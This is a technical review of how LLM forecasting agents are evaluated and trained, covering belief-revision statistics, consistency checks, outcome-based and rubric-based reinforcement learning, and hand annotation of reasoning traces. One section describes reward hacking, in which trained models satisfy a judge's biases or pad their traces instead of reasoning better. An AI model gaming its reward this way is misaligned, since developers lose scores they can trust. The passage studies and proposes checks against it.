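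Some of the caution may be reasonable, because the crowd could react to everything that happened between the two dates, while the model received only one headline. A forecaster with less new information should usually revise less. The scale also made small changes hard to express. The researchers counted any change in the crowd's forecast as a movement, so when the crowd went from 62% to 63%, a model that answered 6 both times was marked wrong.

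Other details of the test could have lowered agreement for reasons unrelated to revision. The models could write at most 1,024 tokens, the same limit that distorted Jo's car-wash test, and any answer in an invalid format received the lowest score. The paper defines the human figure as confidence in the outcome that proved correct, but the models' figure as the probability of Yes. Unless the researchers aligned the two, a rise in one would correspond to a fall in the other on questions that resolved No. The results are a reason to test how stronger models handle news, but they are weak evidence about today's best forecasters.

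### Small, frequent updates

Data on human forecasters also show which revision habits are associated with accuracy. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the ACE tournament and distinguished three habits. *Frequency* is the number of different forecasts a person makes on a question, *magnitude* is the average size of the changes, and *confirmation* is the share of entries that repeat the previous forecast.

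In their example, a forecaster gives Bashar al-Assad a 25% chance of losing power in Syria by a certain date, enters 25% again, then 45%, then 9%. Frequency is 3, because the repeated 25% doesn't count. That repeat is a confirmation, so one entry in four is a confirmation. The two changes are 20 and 36 percentage points, so the magnitude, which is their average, is 28 points.

The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while the least accurate tended to confirm their first judgment or make rare, large changes. Frequent updates and small updates seem to be linked to accuracy for different reasons. Frequent updaters looked at more information and improved as a question went on. People who made small updates were more accurate because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct.

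Copying the pattern would therefore not make a bad forecaster good. Suppose news makes 0.70 the right probability for an event that an agent had put at 0.30, and the agent spreads the change over four days, at 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. It now has a high frequency and a low magnitude. But over those four days its expected Brier score is worse by an average of

$$\frac{0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2+0^2}{4} = 0.035$$

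than if it had moved at once. Its revisions are also predictable, since anyone who saw the first two could guess the next. An agent trained to make small updates could easily learn this trick.

Some experimental evidence suggests that good habits can be taught along with accuracy. The researchers report in Scientific American that they randomly assigned about half of the forecasters to an hour of training. The trained forecasters made smaller, more frequent updates and were more accurate. But the training taught people how to forecast, so it could have changed their updates by improving their judgment.

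People in the tournament revised their forecasts over weeks as events unfolded, whereas an AI agent may make all its revisions within a few minutes as it reads old articles. If the agent began at 0.5 with no information, a large change after its first search may be right. The size of a revision is more informative when the same agent returns to a question day after day.

### Writing down the belief at every step

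All these statistics require a series of beliefs, but many agents state only one. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which produces a series in normal operation. At each of up to ten steps, the language model writes a *belief state* containing a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. In the same response, it chooses its next search or other action. Unlike the Airbnb agent, it keeps its earlier search results as well as the belief state.

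The procedure is "Bayesian" in form because the agent combines an old belief with new evidence to produce a new belief. But the model generates the number directly, with no requirement that it follow Bayes' rule.

Murphy tested the value of the belief state by removing it and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. The test used 400 forecasts from ForecastBench. Half came from prediction markets and similar sites, and half were about whether a published figure, such as a share price, would rise. The score is the Brier Index, $100(1-\sqrt{\text{average Brier score}})$. Higher is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 50.

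| Model | Overall, without belief state | Change on market questions | Change on data questions | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +5.3 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The belief state clearly helped the two Gemini models, almost entirely on market questions, but didn't help GPT-5.4. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gain on market questions is equivalent to lowering the average Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025. Murphy doesn't know why the models differ. The belief state may lead to better searches. It also made repeated runs of the Gemini models agree more, cutting the standard deviation between runs on market questions from about 0.10 to 0.03. GPT-5.4's runs varied slightly more with the belief state.

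Another possibility is that the belief state kept the Gemini models' forecasts from moving too far from the market price, which the agent sees before it starts. Simply repeating the price scored 81.5 on market questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 without the belief state and 84.2 with it. A test without prices would show whether the belief state improves the handling of evidence or mostly keeps forecasts close to a good starting point.

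In a smaller study with 100 questions, Murphy deleted the older search results and left the agent with its latest belief state and newest result. The agent scored 2.4 points higher than with the full history, but the difference was within the margin of error. A written summary may be enough for the agent to continue from, though the study is too small to show that it works better than the full history.

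Murphy also tried making the agent follow Bayes' rule. For each search result, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the answer were Yes, and separately if it were No. With ratings $r(1)$ and $r(0)$, the forecast changed by

$$\text{logit}\,b_T = \text{logit}\,b_0 + \alpha\sum_t \log\frac{r_t(1)+0.5}{r_t(0)+0.5},$$

where $\text{logit}\,b = \log\frac{b}{1-b}$ and $\alpha$ reduces the weight of each result, because several articles often repeat the same fact. If a result rates 8 under Yes and 4 under No, and $\alpha$ is 0.35, a forecast of 0.50 rises to about 0.56. On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 when the model chose its own numbers, even though Murphy picked the $\alpha$ that worked best on those same questions. The arithmetic was right, but the ratings were probably too crude for it to help.

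One of Murphy's traces shows how hard it is to judge a single series of beliefs. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The agent's forecast started at 0.50 and fell to 0.05 after it read that attempts to rename places usually fail. The forecast jumped to 0.65 when the agent found the president's order and a change on Google Maps, and it stayed there through seven more searches, but the agent then submitted 0.28. Murphy says that no new search result caused this last drop. Instead, the model had connected two earlier signs that the site used fixed map images, which someone would have to redraw by hand. The other four runs missed this, and the question resolved No.

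The series does badly on the movement test. Its squared changes add up to 0.70, while a rational forecaster who starts at 0.50 should expect a total of no more than 0.25. An agent that averaged 0.70 over many questions would be overreacting. But in this case the large final change was the best-reasoned step in the trace, and an evaluator could only know that from the written evidence.

### Checking forecasts against each other

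Forecasts made at the same time can also contradict each other. If a model gives the Democratic and Republican candidates a 60% chance each of winning the same election, the two probabilities add up to 120%, even though at most one candidate can win. Someone could bet against both candidates at those odds, paying 40 cents for each bet and getting back a dollar if that candidate loses. At least one of them must lose, so the bettor spends 80 cents and is guaranteed to get back at least a dollar.

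Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit that such a bettor could guarantee. For an event and its opposite, with forecasts $f$ and $g$ that should add up to 1, their formula is

$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{f(1-g)}+\sqrt{(1-f)g}\right).$$

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a violation of about 0.01, the researchers' threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.04. The profit differs from 20 cents because the formula assumes a market whose prices shift as people bet. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on more than half of the question pairs.

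The researchers ran ten consistency checks on forecasting set-ups built from 2024 models, and compared the violations with Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. A positive correlation means more consistent forecasters were more accurate. The ranges cover two sets of questions and two ways of measuring violations.

| Check | What should hold | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
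| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A) | 0.69 to 0.92 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | −0.36 to 0.67 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = the average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B), weighted by the chances of B and not B | −0.11 to 0.77 |
| All ten combined | | 0.49 to 0.85 |

The expected-evidence check is another form of the martingale property. It tests whether today's forecast equals the average of the forecasts the model would make after learning B or its opposite. Results on the check predicted accuracy well in only one of four comparisons, which is a reason to be cautious about using the Martingale Score as a stand-in for accuracy.

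The conditional check did much better, but each correlation used only about a dozen set-ups, and several of these shared a model. Some of the correlation reflects general ability. Error rates on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated 0.38 and 0.55 with the Brier scores on the two sets of questions. The combined checks had higher correlations, 0.49 to 0.66 and 0.62 to 0.85, but the differences are uncertain with so few set-ups.

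When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the targeted checks but didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything passes several of the checks, including negation, without knowing anything. Consistency is therefore more useful for spotting bad forecasts on questions that won't resolve for years than as a training target.

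### Which fault each measure can detect

| Measure | Failure to revise | Overreaction | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale Score | Detects drift towards the original view, but gives a flat line a perfect score | A negative slope is a sign, but overconfident first forecasts also cause one | Detects it between earlier and later beliefs |
| Movement compared with uncertainty | Detects growing certainty with too little movement, but passes a flat line | Detects repeated swings over many questions | Detects it between earlier and later beliefs |
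| Comparison with a human crowd | Detects it if the crowd and the model had the same news | Detects it on the same condition | Does not test for it |
| Frequency, magnitude and confirmation | Repeated confirmation is a warning, but the first forecast may have been good | Large changes are a warning, but the news may have been important | Does not test for it |
| Consistency checks | Do not test for it | Do not test for it | Detect it between related questions |

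An evaluator with a log of probabilities can easily calculate most of these measures, and bad results on several of them are a good reason to read the reasoning traces. A forecast whose probability never changes is the hardest case to judge, and the evaluator usually has to test it by introducing new evidence late in the process.

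## Training forecasters on process scores

A developer who can score a forecaster's reasoning can also train a model with that score as the reward. Most training of AI forecasters has rewarded outcomes instead, so the case for process rewards depends partly on how well outcome rewards already work.

### Rewarding the outcome

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter forecaster with reinforcement learning, which favours attempts that score well. The reward was the negative Brier score, so higher is better. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the early gains from such training at 5% to 10% of the Brier score. It also warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

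The reward arrives only after the event resolves, and any single reward can favour the worse forecast. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the model forecasts 0.7 in one attempt and 0.9 in another. Seven times out of ten, the event happens and the rewards are −0.09 and −0.01, so training favours the overconfident attempt. The other three times, the rewards are −0.49 and −0.81. This larger difference makes 0.7 the better forecast on average, but the model can learn that only from many questions. The reward is also a single number for the whole trace, so it doesn't show which of the agent's searches helped.

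*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait by training on recent events whose outcomes are already known. Its agent searches a news archive but sees only articles published by the forecast date. All the training events happened after the release of the underlying model, GLM-4.5-Air, so the model can't have memorized the results. The agent forecasts each event on several dates and gets a reward for each forecast, which turns 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. However, forecasts of the same event share an outcome, so these tasks carry less information than 3,965 separate events would.

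On a test set of 230 later events, training improved the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of correct top choices from 41.6% to 50.5%. On a second benchmark, FutureX, the Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.528. These scores look high because they add up the errors on every option in a question and can reach 2. Giving every option the same probability scores 0.771 on the first test, which the model beat by only 0.040 before training and by 0.145 after.

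Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, from turning the evidence it found into the wrong probability. They had models make forecasts from each other's evidence and found improvements in both searching and reporting. Outcome rewards can therefore improve an agent's research even when no one grades the research itself.

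They also found a fault in a common training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). It compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the true probability is 0.80 and the attempts cluster closely around it. If the event happens, their errors are all near 0.2 and their Brier scores differ little. If it doesn't, their errors are near 0.8 and the scores differ about four times as much. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so a miss counts no more than a hit, when it should count about four times as much. According to the formula in the paper, training then pushes the model as if the true probability were

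$$\frac{0.8/1}{0.8/1 + 0.2/4} \approx 0.94.$$

With three or more options, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between options. Leaving out the division avoids the problem. In the experiments, including the division made the Brier scores worse but hardly changed how often the top choice was right.

Replay requires a complete and correctly dated archive. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains on live events, with the same Brier reward. It reports that forecasts improved over eight consecutive days of training, with each day's version tested on the same 500 questions. But daily training needs events that resolve quickly, which leaves out most questions about policy or technology.

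### A reward for every segment

Chai and colleagues reward the agent at each fold, when it writes down its belief state and clears its search results. They compute the reward without using the outcome, whereas the training against premature confidence described earlier needs the correct answer.

The agent overwrites its current forecast and list of remaining searches at every fold, but it can only add to its evidence and search history, so a later segment can't delete a fact that has become inconvenient.

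The judge, the language model GLM-5.2, scores each segment with the fifteen-criterion rubric described earlier, which is called SEIPH after its five dimensions.

| Dimension | First criterion | Second criterion | Third criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Looks for facts that could change the forecast | Uses specific queries that cover the main uncertainties | Stops or changes direction when results repeat |
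| Evidence | Identifies its sources and prefers authoritative ones | Checks that evidence is current and fits the right subject, place and time | Does not treat rumours as verified or repeated reports as independent |
| Inference | Separates facts, other people's forecasts and its own inferences | Considers a competing scenario or contrary evidence | Explains how present evidence could produce the outcome |
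| Probability | Ranks the options in line with the evidence | Bases the number on a base rate, a market price or a set of scenarios | Revises in proportion to new evidence |
| History | Records only what the trace supports | Keeps conflicting evidence and uncertainty | Leaves a short, useful note for the next segment |

Each criterion is worth up to 2 points, so a dimension score is the number of points divided by 6. The rubric score $U$ is the average of the five. If a segment gets 5/6 for search, 4/6 for evidence, 4/6 for inference, 3/6 for probability and 6/6 for history, then

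$$U = \frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{5}{6}+\frac{4}{6}+\frac{4}{6}+\frac{3}{6}+\frac{6}{6}\right) = \frac{22}{30} \approx 0.73.$$

The reward also has a gate $G$, which is 1 for a valid segment and 0 for one with a fatal error:

$$r = G\,U - (1-G).$$

The segment's reward is 0.73 if the judge finds no fatal error and −1 if it finds one, regardless of the other marks. The fatal errors are fabricating a fact, distorting the belief state, drifting to a different event or time period, using a leaked outcome, and giving invalid probabilities.

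The gate makes some of the judge's decisions matter far more than others. In the first Airbnb segment, the agent relied on a share price from outside the relevant period. A judge could treat this as a failure to check the time window and deduct two points, which lowers the reward by 0.07, or call it a drift in the time period and give a reward of −1. The instructions don't define the exact boundary between the two errors.

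The judge sees only the current segment and the belief state the agent inherited. It is instructed not to suspect fabrication just because an earlier source is missing. This instruction is necessary because the software has deleted those sources, but it also means that if an invented fact gets past the judge once, it will look like established evidence from then on.

The rubric has an advantage over the statistics on stated beliefs in grading revision, because it can give an agent full marks for keeping its forecast unchanged with good reason or for making a large change that the evidence supports. The judge may still fail to distinguish justified persistence from premature commitment, since judges see the written reasons but can't rerun the model.

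### What the variance theorem assumes

Chai and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for rewarding segments. If an agent receives only a final reward, the training signal for its second segment includes luck from every later search and from the event itself. They prove that a reward at the end of the segment produces the same training update on average, but with less random variation, because it excludes the luck that enters after the segment ends.

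The theorem assumes that the rubric is "calibrated", but in a different sense from calibrated probabilities. The reward for segment $k$ must equal the change that the segment made to the expected final reward:

$$r_k^* = V_{k+1} - V_k,$$

where $V_k$ is the expected final reward given everything that happened before the segment. If the final reward is the negative Brier score, and a segment raises its expected value from −0.25 to −0.16, the calibrated reward is 0.09. If the segment finds nothing that improves the forecast, the calibrated reward is 0, however careful the search was.

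SEIPH doesn't measure this quantity. It might give 0.8 to a careful search that finds nothing and 0.4 to a careless one that happens to find the decisive document. Training compares each reward with the expected reward, so a fixed difference between SEIPH and the calibrated reward would do no harm. But if SEIPH favors different segments than the calibrated reward does, the average update points in a different direction, and the model improves at satisfying the rubric instead of at forecasting. The paper's proof applies to an ideal rubric, and the paper doesn't show that SEIPH is close to one.

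An appendix extends the argument to imperfect rubrics, showing that rubric updates can still be closer to the right update than outcome updates are if the rubric's error is small enough compared with the noise it removes. But that result compares single updates, and averaging many updates reduces noise without reducing a consistent error. Suppose outcome updates have a standard deviation of 10, while rubric updates have a standard deviation of 6 and a constant error of 1. For one update, the typical total error is 10 for outcomes and about 6.1 for the rubric. The two methods are equally accurate when training averages 64 updates, and outcomes are more accurate beyond that. A rubric is therefore most useful when outcomes are scarce, and a developer with many resolved questions has less reason to accept its bias.

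### Where the improvement came from

Chai and colleagues started with Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion parameters, and gave it the fold tool. They then trained it to imitate 4,730 example segments, which GLM-5.2 had screened for fabrication and other errors. They call the segments distilled, which usually means that a stronger model wrote them. Finally, they trained the model with rubric rewards on 680 questions. They trained one version with GRPO and another with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. Training ended before the test questions opened, and the training questions were still unresolved when the model worked on them, so the gains are unlikely to come from leaked answers.

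The table gives the Brier scores. For the two agents without belief states, the Polymarket figures follow from the paper's comparison with market prices.

| Version | Polymarket, 126 questions | ForecastBench, 229 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| With belief states | 0.193 | – |
| With belief states and supervised training | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| The same, then rubric reward with PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |
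| The same, then rubric reward with GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| Base model, rubric reward with PPO only | 0.238 | 0.197 |
| Base model, rubric reward with GRPO only | 0.162 | 0.179 |
| Market price | 0.134 | – |

On Polymarket, the full PPO version improved by 0.074. Belief states account for 38% of that, supervised training for 42% and the rubric reward for 20%. On ForecastBench, the rubric reward accounts for 87% of the 0.047 improvement. The headline comparison with larger models such as GPT-5.5 combines the effects of all three, because those models ran without the fold tool.

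The rubric's gain on Polymarket could easily be chance. If the two versions' forecasts typically differ by 0.15, the standard error of the gap between their scores is at most about 0.013 over 126 questions, and the gap is 0.015. On ForecastBench, the same assumption gives a standard error of at most 0.010 and a gap of 0.041, which would be hard to explain by chance. But ForecastBench questions can share causes, such as a week of falling share prices. With ten questions per cluster and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would grow, and the gap would be about two and a half standard errors instead of about four. The paper also reports only one training run for each version, and a second run might have turned out differently.

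The GRPO results are less favourable. After supervised training, GRPO improved the Polymarket score by only 0.002. When Chai and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, with no belief states or supervised training, the score reached 0.162, almost the same as with the full GRPO version. PPO without belief states made the Polymarket score worse. Chai and colleagues conclude that belief states make rubric training effective. The PPO results fit that conclusion, but the GRPO scores with and without belief states differ by 0.002 on one benchmark and 0.003 on the other. The agents without belief states also had no supervised training and received one reward for the whole trace, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of belief states.

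One possible reason for GRPO's weaker results is how it scales rewards within a group of four attempts. If it divides by the standard deviation, as the standard version does, one fatal error can shrink the differences between the other attempts' scaled rewards. In a group with rewards of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, the gap between 0.70 and 0.80 is 1.8 standard deviations. If the last attempt gets −1 for a fatal error instead, the same gap is only 0.13 standard deviations, so training hardly distinguishes the better reasoning from the worse. Running GRPO without the division would test this.

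PPO wasn't better everywhere either. On FutureX questions with listed answers, where scores depend on picking the right one, it did about as well as the supervised model, and GRPO did better than both. On Polymarket, PPO picked the right side on 97 questions and the supervised model on 98, so PPO's small gain came from how confident its forecasts were. All 26 of its forecasts above 90% confidence were right, but a forecaster with 95% accuracy would also get 26 out of 26 about a quarter of the time.

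The model may also have learned to rely on market prices. The rubric accepts a market price as a basis for a probability, the agent can find prices through search, and on Polymarket the price alone scored better than every agent. Looking up the price more often, or staying closer to it, would improve the Brier score without better analysis. Blocking access to prices for both the supervised and the rubric-trained versions would show how much of the gain remains.

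### No comparison with outcome training

Chai and colleagues didn't train any model on outcomes in the same set-up, so their results show that a model can improve with rubric rewards, but not that it improves more than it would with outcome rewards. Comparing their results with Ye and colleagues' results doesn't show this either, because the two projects use different models, questions and versions of the Brier score.

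A fair test would train the same supervised model on the same 680 questions, with the negative Brier score as the reward. Many of the questions resolve within a week, so the wait for outcomes would be tolerable. A third version could combine both rewards.

Another useful control would be to assign the rubric scores at random. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite evidence that models can improve substantially from reinforcement learning even when the reward is spurious. If random scores produced much of the same gain, little of it could be credited to the rubric's content.

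### Did the trained agents revise well?

The belief states also allowed Chai and colleagues to compare the first and last recorded forecasts.

| Benchmark | PPO, first to last | GRPO, first to last |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 229 questions | 0.200 to 0.160 | 0.176 to 0.183 |
| FutureX, 53 questions | 0.153 to 0.133 | 0.121 to 0.116 |
| Polymarket, 126 questions | 0.177 to 0.147 | 0.187 to 0.153 |

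Five of the six Brier scores improved. PPO's scores changed little over the last quarter of the folds, so the agent could perhaps have stopped earlier. On ForecastBench, GRPO's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its forecasts got slightly worse, so rising confidence was not a sign of progress there.

The PPO agent's first beliefs on ForecastBench were no better than the base model's final answers, so all of its gain came after the first fold. This would be expected if the rubric had taught it to revise well, but the analysis leaves out the supervised model, which may have revised just as much before receiving any rubric reward. Revisions can also improve a forecast without showing much skill. When asked whether a character would say "Leprechaun" in a television episode, the GRPO agent raised its forecast from 0.04 to 0.94 after learning that a central character was half leprechaun,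 but it had also found and used a high market price.

The paper offers little direct validation of the rubric. It doesn't report whether human graders agree with the judge, or whether segments with higher scores lead to more accurate forecasts. GLM-5.2 both screened the supervised examples and assigned the rewards, so anything it consistently misjudges could affect both stages. The best evidence for the rubric is that forecasts improved after training on it, and the strength of that evidence depends on the ForecastBench gap.

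### Using outcomes to choose the rubric

Echo, a forecasting system from the company UniPat AI, uses outcomes to select a rubric and then uses that rubric in training. Machine Heart's *Echo*, a secondary account, describes the selection process. A language model proposes criteria, each with a scale from 1 to 5. The system scores several models' reasoning on these criteria, ranks the models, and compares this ranking with one based on the accuracy of their forecasts. It then revises the criteria, separately for each field, to bring the two rankings closer together.

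UniPat AI (2026) says in a press release that the best rubric for politics has 20 dimensions. One is whether the forecaster notices that an expected event has not happened, and another is whether it distinguishes what politicians say from what they do. Both seem sensible, and a general rubric like SEIPH could miss them.

Criteria chosen because they reproduce a ranking of models can easily match it by chance. UniPat AI's leaderboard has 12 models. If the search used all 12 and tried a thousand rubrics unrelated to accuracy, the best one would probably still have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with accuracy. A rubric could also match the ranking because it measures general ability, since stronger models tend to both write and forecast better. Testing the chosen rubric on new models, and on good and bad forecasts by the same model, would address both problems.

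The published results don't show whether the approach works. EchoZ-1.0, the trained model, leads the company's own leaderboard with a rating of 1034.2, against 1032.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the usual chess scale, a two-point lead means winning about 50.3% of comparisons. UniPat AI reports that EchoZ kept its lead when the company changed the scoring settings and removed data, and it publishes the forecasts for others to check. But neither account compares EchoZ with a version trained without the rubric, so the rubric's contribution is unknown.

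### Learning to please the judge

A model trained on a judge's scores may learn what earns high scores instead of how to reason. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The bias might favor long answers or answers that praise themselves. Training raises the total score, and *reward hacking* occurs when the part from bias rises while true quality stays flat or falls.

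Mahmoud and colleagues measured this on medical and scientific questions. They trained a small model with either a weak judge or a strong one and checked the results with three leading models. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three leading models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

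The most common error was giving credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer satisfied only some of them. SEIPH has many criteria like this. For example, its second evidence criterion requires the agent to check that its evidence is current, direct, and about the correct subject, measure, place and time. A lenient judge might give full marks to an agent that mentions only the date.

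A better judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Rewarding visible effort can also encourage unproductive work. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined a model trained with an earlier rubric method on competition mathematics. In 48.1% of its attempts, the model kept rewriting and rechecking its work, often without finishing. The paper proposes tying each mark to a particular step and preventing the rubric from raising an attempt's overall standing. SEIPH partly does this by rewarding segments separately, and its judge is instructed not to reward length or the number of searches. Still, the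 rubric-trained forecasters produced longer traces than the supervised model, by 14% with PPO and 24% with GRPO. Most of the extra text was reasoning, which may have been useful or may only have earned higher marks from the judge.

Other proposed remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubric before training begins. Both could help with a rubric like SEIPH, but neither can show whether high scores correlate with accurate forecasts.

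Unlike most other work graded with rubrics, forecasts can eventually be checked against events. If DeepForecaster-PPO had learned only to get high scores from GLM-5.2, its Brier score on ForecastBench should not have improved. The improvement is strong evidence against the claim that rubric training teaches nothing else, but it doesn't show that longer training would be safe, since the 680 questions amount to only 136 updates. In the medical experiment with the weak judge, scores on an outside benchmark rose until step 200, but by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of that gain.

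The PPO agent without belief states may be an example of the problem, since its Polymarket forecasts got worse while it trained on the rubric. If its rubric scores rose over the same period, it was learning to satisfy the judge at the expense of accuracy. Developers can check for this by saving the model at regular intervals and comparing its rubric scores with its Brier scores on a separate set of resolved questions. *Rubric Dropout* makes a similar comparison using a second, stronger judge, and notes that a judge that is too lenient by a fixed amount can't make the two curves move in opposite directions. If the rubric score keeps rising while the forecasts get worse, the developer should stop training and return to an earlier version.

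## Annotating reasoning and testing the scores

To check whether an LLM judge grades as people would, an evaluator needs traces that people have graded by hand, using rules clear enough for a second group to repeat the grading. Some of the most detailed rules come from studies of agents that write code or handle customer requests. Much of the method also applies to forecasting, though the levels of agreement may differ.

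### Choosing the unit and the categories

Annotators must first decide whether to label single steps or whole segments. Single steps suit errors of fact and logic, while segments suit belief revision, because a change in probability is only visible by comparing two stated beliefs. The choice also affects how often annotators agree. If two people notice the same misreading but one labels step 40 and the other labels step 41, an exact comparison counts this as complete disagreement.

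Annotators need a rule for what counts as an error. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators look for errors in 50 failed traces. An annotator could mark a step as an error only by citing something the step contradicted, such as the task instructions, an earlier observation or the agent's own claim. The researchers rejected vague reasons like "the agent seems off-track". Annotators also couldn't use their own knowledge of the task to fill in steps that the agent hadn't written down.

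With that rule, annotators would catch the Airbnb agent's failure to check the time window, but the rule is harder to apply to the size of a revision, because they can't read off a trace how far the probability should move. To address this, each annotator could read the new evidence and write down the range of forecasts they would accept before looking at the agent's number.

It also helps to label separately whether a step is wrong and whether the mistake mattered. Qi and colleagues' annotators found 381 errors, of which 50 were the decisive error in their trace. Of the other 331, the agent later repaired 62%, and 31% persisted to the end. The remaining 7% were never repaired but had no effect, as when an agent miscounted its search results and then never used the count. If forecasting agents repair their mistakes as often, a simple count of errors would be a poor guide to the final forecast.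 (The percentages are rough. The annotators often disagreed about what became of an error, and the protocol kept only unanimous labels, yet all 331 errors have one.)

### Hiding the outcome and the later steps

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency, after learning that an event happened, to overestimate how foreseeable it was. It can add to the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in ratings of decisions. An annotator who knows that Airbnb's shares didn't reach $188 in the window may think that anyone would have looked up the market's rules first, and mark the agent down for not doing so.

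Hiding the outcome helps, but the rest of the trace can give away much the same information. An annotator who reads ahead sees the agent discover the clause about market creation and can then blame it for not knowing the clause earlier. Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, address this with causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE). The judge grades each step from the question and the earlier steps alone:

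$$g_k = J(s_k \mid Q, s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}),$$

where $J$ is the judge, $Q$ is the question and $s_k$ is the step it is grading. With this restriction, a judge could still criticize the jump to 0.98, because the agent hadn't established when the price occurred. It couldn't criticize the agent for ignoring a clause that it hadn't yet found.

Do and colleagues tested the method on 200 solutions to mathematics problems. Experts in mathematics education had labelled each step for relevance (whether it addresses a necessary part of the problem) and coherence (whether it follows from the earlier steps). Labels for correctness came from existing datasets. Seven language models then graded the steps, either with CaSE or by looking at the whole solution.

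The largest reported gains were for correctness. On grade-school problems, Qwen3-32B's agreement with the labels rose from 73% to 93%. But this comparison doesn't look fair. The paper also reports macro-F1, which gives flawed and sound steps equal weight, and the two measures together limit how many of the labels can mark flaws. If both measures cover all the steps together, at least 19% of the items were flawed in the whole-solution test and at most 12% in the CaSE test, so the two sets of grades can't have been compared with the same labels.

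The relevance and coherence figures don't have this problem, and their gains were small for the stronger judges. Qwen3-32B improved from 87% to 91% on relevance and from 90% to 91% on coherence, while GPT-4o fell from 91% to 90% on coherence. Some of the improvement may also come from grading one step at a time, which lets the judge focus on that step. Testing a judge that grades single steps but can see the later ones would separate that effect from the effect of hindsight. The better argument for CaSE is that a forecaster can't use evidence it hasn't found yet, so a grader shouldn't expect it to.

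A judge that sees only earlier steps can't tell whether the agent later repaired a mistake. To address this, annotators can first grade each step without seeing the later ones, then read the whole trace to label the consequences.

### When annotators need the outcome

Some annotation tasks require annotators to know the outcome. Qi and colleagues also built a benchmark of 486 failed traces in which annotators looked for the decisive error. They define it as the earliest step where acting correctly, and continuing correctly afterwards, would have turned the failure into a success. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) had annotators work backwards through coding traces from the failed software test. The annotators found the step that produced the error, then the earlier decision that led to it, and continued until no earlier mistake remained.

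This is a sensible way to debug an agent, but it is hard to adapt to forecasting. A forecast of 0.45 for an event that doesn't happen is neither a success nor a failure, so an annotator has no failed test to start from.

Knowing how a run failed can also greatly change which step gets the blame. In Qi and colleagues' coding traces, GPT-5.4 chose the same step as the human majority 56% of the time when it had the task's full specification and the details of the failed tests, but 10% of the time when it had only the trace and knew that the run had failed. The human annotators had the extra information too, so their labels partly reflect facts the agent didn't have. They had also seen GPT-5.4's suggestions, which may have raised the 56%.

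### From independent labels to an LLM judge

Annotators should label the traces before they see one another's answers or a model's. Qi and colleagues instead gave their benchmark's annotators suggestions from three language models, because the traces were long and difficult. No single model determined the final labels, since the models' suggestions matched them in 53% to 77% of the customer-service traces and 31% to 56% of the coding traces. But three people who read the same suggestions will probably agree more than they would have without them.

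The annotators need a rule for settling disagreements. Suppose each of three annotators notices a real flaw 80% of the time and wrongly marks a sound step as flawed 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The table compares two rules under these assumptions.

| Rule | Real flaws kept | Sound steps wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 51% | 0.01% |
| Two of three must agree | 90% | 0.7% |

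Requiring unanimity misses almost half the real flaws and avoids only a few false ones. Qi and colleagues required it when counting errors in the 50 traces, so the true number was probably higher than the 381 they reported. They used a majority vote for decisive errors.

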